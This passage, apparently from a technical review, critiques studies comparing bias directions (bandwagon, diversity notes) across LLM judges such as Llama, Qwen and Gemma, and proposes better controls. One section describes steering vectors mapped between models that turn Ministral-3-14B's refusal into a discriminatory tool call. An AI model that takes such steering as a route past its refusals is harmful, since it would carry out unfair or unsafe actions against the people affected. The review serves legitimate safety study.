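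Two estimates of the same direction from the same model won't agree perfectly, so a cosine between models should be compared with a ceiling as well as a chance level. Xu and colleagues give a ceiling above 0.91, which they describe as the agreement between bootstrap estimates (vectors refitted on resampled data). However, the table they cite for this shows the agreement between different estimation methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Methods of the same family agree at 0.91 or more, but they all use the same data, so their agreement doesn't measure how much a vector would change with new data. The table also averages over unfavourable cues, whereas the comparison between models uses the favourable refinement cue.

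The missing figure could change the conclusion. If errors in the two models are independent, the observed cosine is roughly

$$c_{AB} \approx \rho\,\sqrt{r_A\, r_B},$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine between the true directions and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the cosines between independent estimates within each model. Take an observed cosine of 0.55. If both $r$ values are 0.91, $\rho$ is about 0.60 and the directions are clearly different. If both are 0.60, $\rho$ is about 0.92 and they are nearly the same.

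Within Llama, classifier-type and mean-type vectors have cosines of 0.55 to 0.65. Changing the estimation method in one model lowers the cosine about as much as changing the model does, so a cosine near 0.55 between models is weak evidence of a difference between architectures.

### The same layer number at different depths

Layer 25 is about 78% of the way through Llama's 32 layers, 63% through Qwen's 40 and 52% through Gemma's 48. Llama has seven layers left to turn the hidden state into a score, while Gemma has 23.

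The gap between Llama and Gemma is 26% of total depth, or about 21 layers in an 80-layer model. Directions can change a lot over that distance. Huang and colleagues compared bias directions from different layers of one 80-layer model and found cosines above 0.7 between neighbouring middle layers, but below 0.3 between distant layers. A rotation can account for some of the change, but only the part that turns the whole space together.

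Differences in depth only partly explain the pattern in the table. Llama and Gemma are the furthest apart in depth and, as expected, have the lowest cosine for every cue. But Llama and Qwen have the highest cosines, even though Qwen and Gemma are closer in depth. Murphy and Brostow control for depth by comparing models at the same percentage of depth. They found that agreement between model families on the geometry of words rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87% depth, where 1 is a perfect match. If biases behave similarly, Gemma's layer 25 was a poor choice for this comparison.

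### A cosine of 0.01

Huang and colleagues compared the mean-difference vectors of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Both models have 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, so they could directly compute the cosine similarity between vectors at matching layers. The average similarity was 0.010. By family of bias, it was 0.039 for judgment, −0.003 for information processing, −0.001 for social bias and 0.006 for response bias. They conclude that each model encodes biases in its own directions.

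They describe no rotation or other alignment before this comparison. The cosine can be computed because the vectors have the same number of coordinates, but those coordinates don't necessarily correspond between models. Two models can share a direction perfectly and still have a raw cosine near zero, as in the example of judges A and B. The result is therefore compatible with the cosines of about 0.5 that Xu and colleagues found after alignment. It also supports Huang and colleagues' advice against copying a steering vector unchanged from one model into another.

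Their test of probes leads to the same conclusion. Probes trained on one model had 100% accuracy on that model but averaged 49.7% on the other, which is chance. This failure to transfer can't show that the models represent biases differently, because the probes came from their first design and, by their own account, mostly detected whether the prompt had an extra instruction to think carefully. Both models represent that instruction, since a probe trained on either one detects it every time, yet the probes still didn't transfer.

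Huang and colleagues suggest that the directions play the same role in both models, because bias fell along similar curves as steering got stronger, with a correlation of 0.62. But two curves that both fall as steering gets stronger will correlate whatever the cause. Random directions also reduced bias nearly as much, so the similar curves may show only that both models respond to disturbance in similar ways.

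### A comparison that would decide

A decisive study needs a well-tested map between the models before it compares any bias vectors. The number of calibration texts should exceed the number of dimensions in the largest hidden state, so 10,000 would be reasonable for these three judges. The texts should include answers with harmless notes, such as a date or a word count, so that the map also covers the directions in which notes move the hidden state. The data for the bias vectors should not reuse any of the calibration questions. The researchers should compare layers at the same percentage of depth and choose among them by how well the map aligns new texts, never by how well the bias vectors agree.

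Researchers can test the comparison method on a case with a known answer by applying a random rotation to Llama's hidden states and treating the result as a second model. The method should return cosines close to 1 for all of Llama's bias vectors. If it returns 0.5, cosines of 0.5 between real models would be weak evidence of how similar the models are.

For bias vectors, the average activation shift from adding a note to the same answers is a better choice than the classifier vector, because a map fitted between models transfers shifts directly. The average should include every answer, even those whose scores didn't change. Selecting answers by score drop gives each judge a different set of texts and makes the vector also encode the low score the judge is about to give.

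With seven cue types, each pair of models yields 49 cosines, 7 for matching cues and 42 for mismatched ones, all with their original signs. The study would also need vectors from separate halves of the data in each model to measure noise. It would need a map fitted to shuffled pairs of texts to measure how much agreement the method produces by chance.

Suppose the matching cosines average 0.55, and vectors from separate halves have a cosine of 0.60. If the mismatched cosines average 0.50, the models share mainly a general reaction to notes or to suspect answers, and little of the similarity is specific to a bias such as bandwagon. If the mismatched cosines average 0.05, the models share a separate direction for each bias, and noise explains most of the gap between 0.55 and 1.

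The matching cosines could also fall to the level of the shuffled map, even though the real map aligns ordinary answers well. The next step would then be to fit a general linear map on the same calibration texts. If that map restores the match, the models share the directions but stretch them differently. If it doesn't, each judge has its own bandwagon direction, and the two directions at most play the same role.

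## Does the same direction work in another model?

Whether one judge's bandwagon vector aligns with another's depends heavily on the map between their hidden states. A more practical question is whether a direction works the same way in a second model. Transferring the vector to that model and using it to steer or detect bias there tests this directly. Repeating the analysis separately in each model, or comparing how two models respond to their own vectors, is easier but gives much weaker evidence of a shared direction.

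### The same plots in Qwen and Gemma

Xu and colleagues repeated part of their Llama-3.1-8B analysis on Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared favourable refinement notes ("carefully revised") with unfavourable diversity notes ("provided by an extremist"). For answers whose scores had moved far enough in the expected direction, they subtracted the hidden state without the note from the hidden state with it, at layers 5, 15 and 25. They plotted these differences with multidimensional scaling, which places points on a flat page while preserving the distances between them as closely as possible. In all three models, the two cue types move further apart from layer 5 to layer 25. Xu and colleagues infer that this is a general property of LLM judges rather than an artifact of one architecture.

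The plots show that Qwen and Gemma each react differently to the two notes, but not that either model reacts along the same directions as Llama. Rotating or flipping such a plot doesn't change the distances between points, so we can't compare positions on Qwen's plot with positions on Gemma's. Two models with unrelated directions would produce the same picture, as long as each reacts differently to the two notes.

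It is not surprising that the plots separate refinement from diversity, since the notes use different words. The selected refinement answers had also gained points while the selected diversity answers had lost them, so the plots may only be separating rising scores from falling ones. For Llama, though, Xu and colleagues also plotted bandwagon against diversity, which both lower the score, and found the same separation. Their plots for Qwen and Gemma cover only refinement and diversity. Two-dimensional plots also leave out much of the variation in the shifts. In Llama at layer 25, the main axis of the shifts accounts for 39% to 47% of their variance, depending on the cue, and the first five axes together account for 83% to 89%.

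Separately fitted vectors could allow a better comparison, still without a map between the models. With seven cue types, each model has 21 angles between pairs of vectors. Rotating a model's hidden states doesn't change these angles, so they can be compared across models. If the bandwagon vector is close to the diversity vector and far from the sentiment vector in Llama, one can check whether the same is true in Qwen. Some of the agreement would come from the format of the cues, since bracketed notes at the end of an answer probably resemble one another in any model.

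The steering results, their controls and the detector that predicts lost points all come from Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen and Gemma, the evidence consists of score drops, plots and aligned cosines. It does not show whether Qwen's own bandwagon vector lowers Qwen's scores. Xu and colleagues already had that vector and could have tested it without a map between models.

### Similar responses to steering

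Huang and colleagues steered two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, each with its own vectors. They base their claim that these vectors play the same role in both models on the correlation between the two models' responses ($r(246) = .621$).

The 246 is the degrees of freedom, which for a correlation is the number of pairs minus two, so there are 248 pairs. Huang and colleagues tested four families of bias at 31 strengths from 0 to 3 and at three layers per model. Only layers 5 and 10 were tested in both models, and four families, 31 strengths and two layers make exactly 248 combinations. Each pair is therefore almost certainly the bias scores of Llama and Qwen at one combination.

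The 248 points lie on eight curves per model, and neighbouring points on a curve use the same vector on the same 100 test items, at strengths that differ by 0.1. The points are therefore not independent, and a p-value that assumes they are greatly overstates the evidence.

Since bias falls with steering strength in both models, strength alone would produce a correlation, and we can estimate how large. Across the full set of results, Huang and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.87 between strength and bias score. If each model's score had this correlation with strength and the two scores were otherwise unrelated, we would expect a correlation between them of about

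$$(-0.87) \times (-0.87) \approx 0.76.$$

This figure is rough because it mixes rank correlations with ordinary ones and because the −0.87 covers all the layers tested. But it is higher than the 0.62 that Huang and colleagues offer as evidence of similarity.

The curves may also fall together because both models are breaking down. In an early sweep, accuracy on ten very easy factual questions dropped from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5, and to zero at 1.0 and above. A model that stops giving sensible answers also gives fewer biased ones. The random-vector results also fit this explanation. At a strength of 1.5, random and learned vectors did not differ significantly in their effect in any of the eight combinations of model and bias family.

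A more informative analysis would subtract the average score at each strength, then check whether Llama's curve for judgment biases is closer to Qwen's curve for judgment biases than to Qwen's curve for social biases. The existing data would be enough for this.

In a second comparison, Huang and colleagues used each model's own probe to take a readout at every token as the model wrote. Some prompts encouraged a mental shortcut and others warned against it. The two models' readouts correlated at 0.40 to 0.59 for three of the four families. The researchers take this as a sign of partly shared dynamics.

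The prompts may explain these correlations as well. Each probe had learned to tell the encouraging prompts from the warning ones, so both readouts should follow the type of prompt, whether or not the models have any direction in common. We can estimate how much correlation this would cause from Cohen's $d$, the distance between the average readouts for the two prompt types in standard deviations. With equal numbers of each type, the correlation between readout and prompt type is

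$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2+4}},$$

and multiplying the values for the two models gives the correlation we would expect if prompt type were all that their readouts shared.

| Bias family | $d$ in Llama | $d$ in Qwen | Expected from prompt type | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 1.45 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Information processing | 2.81 | 1.54 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Social | 4.03 | 2.89 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
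| Response | 0.11 | 1.29 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The calculation assumes that the reported correlations were computed over both types of prompt together. If they were, the expected values are about the same size as the reported ones and rank in the same order, so a shared direction would explain little more.

### Carrying a direction through a learned map

A real transfer experiment estimates a direction in one model, translates it and uses it in another. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, did this for tool calls, the commands a language model uses to operate other software. They wanted to know when a model proposes a call that carries out a harmful request, which it can do even while refusing in its text. They used three pairs of models: Qwen3.5-9B and 27B, Ministral-3-8B and 14B, and Llama-3.1-8B and 70B.

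In the smaller model they took 35 harmful scenarios in five languages and sampled four responses to each version. For input $x_i$, let $z_i$ be the share of responses with a harmful call and $A_S(x_i)$ the hidden state just before the response. Within each language, the direction is

$$\tilde d_S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)\,A_S(x_i),$$

and they add up the results for the five languages. Inputs that cause more harmful calls than average pull the direction toward their own hidden states, and the other inputs push it away.

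They then gave both models the same harmless inputs and fitted a linear map from the smaller model's hidden states to the larger one's,

$$A_R(x) \approx W A_S(x) + b.$$

To keep the fit manageable, they reduced each model's hidden states to their 256 main axes of variation and used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. They fitted the map without using harmful requests. The direction for the larger model is $W\tilde d_S$, scaled to length one. The constant $b$ cancels because a direction is a difference between hidden states.

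Bonás and colleagues report successful transfer to models of up to 70 billion parameters. (Their figure of 21.95 percentage points fewer unsafe calls is for transfer to Arabic within Llama-3.1-8B, not between models.) In one example, a user asks the model to filter out job candidates who went to public school or live in low-income neighbourhoods. Ministral-3-14B refuses. When they add the direction mapped from the 8B model, it proposes a call that applies the discriminatory filter, as it does with a direction estimated in the 14B model itself. This is only one example, but damage alone would be unlikely to produce a well-formed call with the right filter, whereas many kinds of damage could stop a model from making a harmful call.

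The transfer is not fully automatic, since the layer and strength are chosen separately for each larger model. For Llama-3.1-70B, the chosen layer is the second-to-last. A vector added there may do little more than make the tokens that open a tool call more likely, just as a vector added near the end of a judge model may only make a low digit more likely.

Each pair in this experiment also comes from a single model family. Bonás and colleagues report that 2025 work by Oozeer and colleagues and by Bello and colleagues used learned maps to move general safety interventions from smaller models to larger ones. Murphy and Brostow used a rotation to move word directions between model families, and the directions kept most of their steering effect. But none of these experiments moved a judging bias.

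### What a mapped bandwagon vector would show

It is easy to misread a successful transfer. If the map is accurate, then

$$W\tilde d_S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)\,W A_S(x_i) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)\,A_R(x_i),$$

where $b$ drops out because the weights $z_i - \bar z$ add up to zero. The right-hand side is the direction one would get by taking the larger model's own hidden states and labelling them with the smaller model's behaviour.

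Suppose we average the shift that a bandwagon note about reviewers causes in Llama as a judge, and map it into Qwen. If the map is accurate, the result is Qwen's own average shift for the same answers. The experiment therefore tests whether a map fitted on text without bandwagon notes still holds for text with them. If it does, the two models relate the note to everything else they represent in roughly the same way, which would be a real finding. A map fitted on answers that already had bandwagon notes would succeed almost by construction.

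Reducing the space to 256 axes removes any part of a vector that lies outside them, and scaling the result to length one hides the loss. If the axes contain only a tenth of the vector's squared length, the mapped vector still has length one but reflects only that tenth. Xu and colleagues found that bias-related shifts in Llama lie off the main axes of variation, so the mapping could remove most of a judge's bias vector. Researchers should report how much of the vector the mapping keeps.

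Xu and colleagues predict from their aligned cosines, but don't test, that a correction built on one judge would still work on another, with a "noticeably attenuated" effect. Some arithmetic supports this. If the mapped vector has a cosine of 0.55 with the second judge's own vector, a push of length $\alpha$ moves the hidden state by $0.55\alpha$ along that vector. If nothing else affected the score, a push 1.8 times as long would restore the full effect. It would also enlarge the perpendicular part, initially about $0.84\alpha$, which may be harmless or may disrupt the judge in other ways.

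Even within one model, the cosine between two vectors is a poor predictor of how similar their effects are. In Llama at layer 25, the geometric median and the classifier vector have an average cosine of 0.65. Subtracting the geometric median closes 47% of the bandwagon gap, and subtracting the classifier vector closes 56%, each at its own best layer and strength. Vectors that point in noticeably different directions can therefore have similar effects, so transfer between judges may work better than one would predict from the aligned cosines.

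To find out, one would add the mapped Llama vector to Qwen while it scores plain answers, and compare the drop with three others. Qwen's own vector gives the effect to aim for. Llama's authority vector, sent through the same map, shows how much of the drop is specific to bandwagon. Random Llama vectors sent through the map are a fairer control than random vectors drawn in Qwen's space, because the map turns them toward the directions in which Qwen's hidden states vary most. Suppose Qwen's own vector lowers scores by 1.7 points, the mapped bandwagon vector by 1.0 and mapped random vectors by 0.3. The transfer then recovers half of the available effect,

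$$\frac{1.0 - 0.3}{1.7 - 0.3} = 0.5.$$

If the mapped authority vector also lowers scores by 1.0, though, what transferred is a general tendency to mark answers down.

A probe needs a map in the opposite direction. Llama's probe expects Llama's hidden states, so one first translates Qwen's hidden state $h_Q$ and then applies the Llama weights:

$$w_L \cdot (M h_Q + c) + b_L.$$

Here $M$ and $c$ define the fitted map from Qwen to Llama, and $b_L$ is the probe's constant. Detection requires no strength tuning and carries no risk of breaking the model. The prediction target should be whether Qwen's own score falls, since detecting the note alone is too easy.

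Even then, a good AUC has a less interesting explanation. Some answers may lose points with any judge, perhaps because they are short or hard to check. Llama's ordinary readout, taken from Llama's own hidden states, would then predict Qwen's drops without any map at all. That makes it a useful control, along with a detector that sees only the text.

### Architecture is only one of the differences

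If a well-controlled transfer from Llama to Qwen failed, that would not show that the bias direction depends on the architecture, although Huang and colleagues called bias representations "architecture-dependent" after their unmapped probes failed to transfer. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are both decoder-only transformers with the same number of layers and the same hidden-state length. In the broad features that people usually mean by architecture, they are about as similar as two separately developed models can be.

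Xu and colleagues' comparison of Llama, Qwen and Gemma has the same problem. Their three judges are also decoder-only transformers, but they differ in training data, tokenizer, size and post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and produce answers people prefer. Any of these differences could change how a judge responds to a note about reviewers. Even a perfect match would not show that the direction is universal, because the three models share a basic design and probably learned from much of the same public text.

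To separate these causes, a study has to change one thing at a time. The most useful starting point is to compare two copies of one model that differ only in their random starting weights, which measures how much two bandwagon directions differ when nothing of interest has changed. If the aligned cosine between the copies' directions were only 0.6, the 0.58 between Llama and Qwen would be close to the best possible result. If it were 0.95, 0.58 would suggest a real difference between the families.

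Comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with its instruction-tuned version would isolate the effect of post-training. The tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so much of the coordinate system should carry over, and one can compute the cosine between the two models' directions before fitting any map. The comparison would also test a claim behind Huang and colleagues' four families of bias. They attribute response biases, such as choosing the first option in a list, to training on human feedback, and trace the other families to patterns known from human psychology. If they are right, the response direction should be weak or absent in the base model, while the judgment direction should already be present. Their results can't confirm this because they took their directions only from instruction-tuned models.

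The pairs that Bonás and colleagues used come closer to isolating size, though a larger sibling also has more layers and longer hidden states. They also varied numerical precision, about the smallest change one can make to a model, by running a copy of each smaller model with its weights rounded to 4 bits. They then used that copy's harmful calls to label the hidden states of the 16-bit original, and report that this gave stable directions even from very few scenarios. This result shows that the two versions make harmful calls on related inputs, but not that they have the same direction, because all the hidden states came from the original.

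To test whether the direction depends on architecture, researchers could compare a transformer with a state-space model, which has no attention. A state-space model reads the prompt in order and carries a fixed-size summary from one token to the next, so a note about reviewers can affect the score only if information about it remains in that summary. They would train both models at a similar size on the same data, with the same tokenizer and post-training, and then fit a map between their activations on ordinary text. If the transformer's bandwagon vector, once mapped, lowered the state-space model's scores, and mapped vectors for other cues did not, the direction would probably come from what the two models had learned and not from how they process text.
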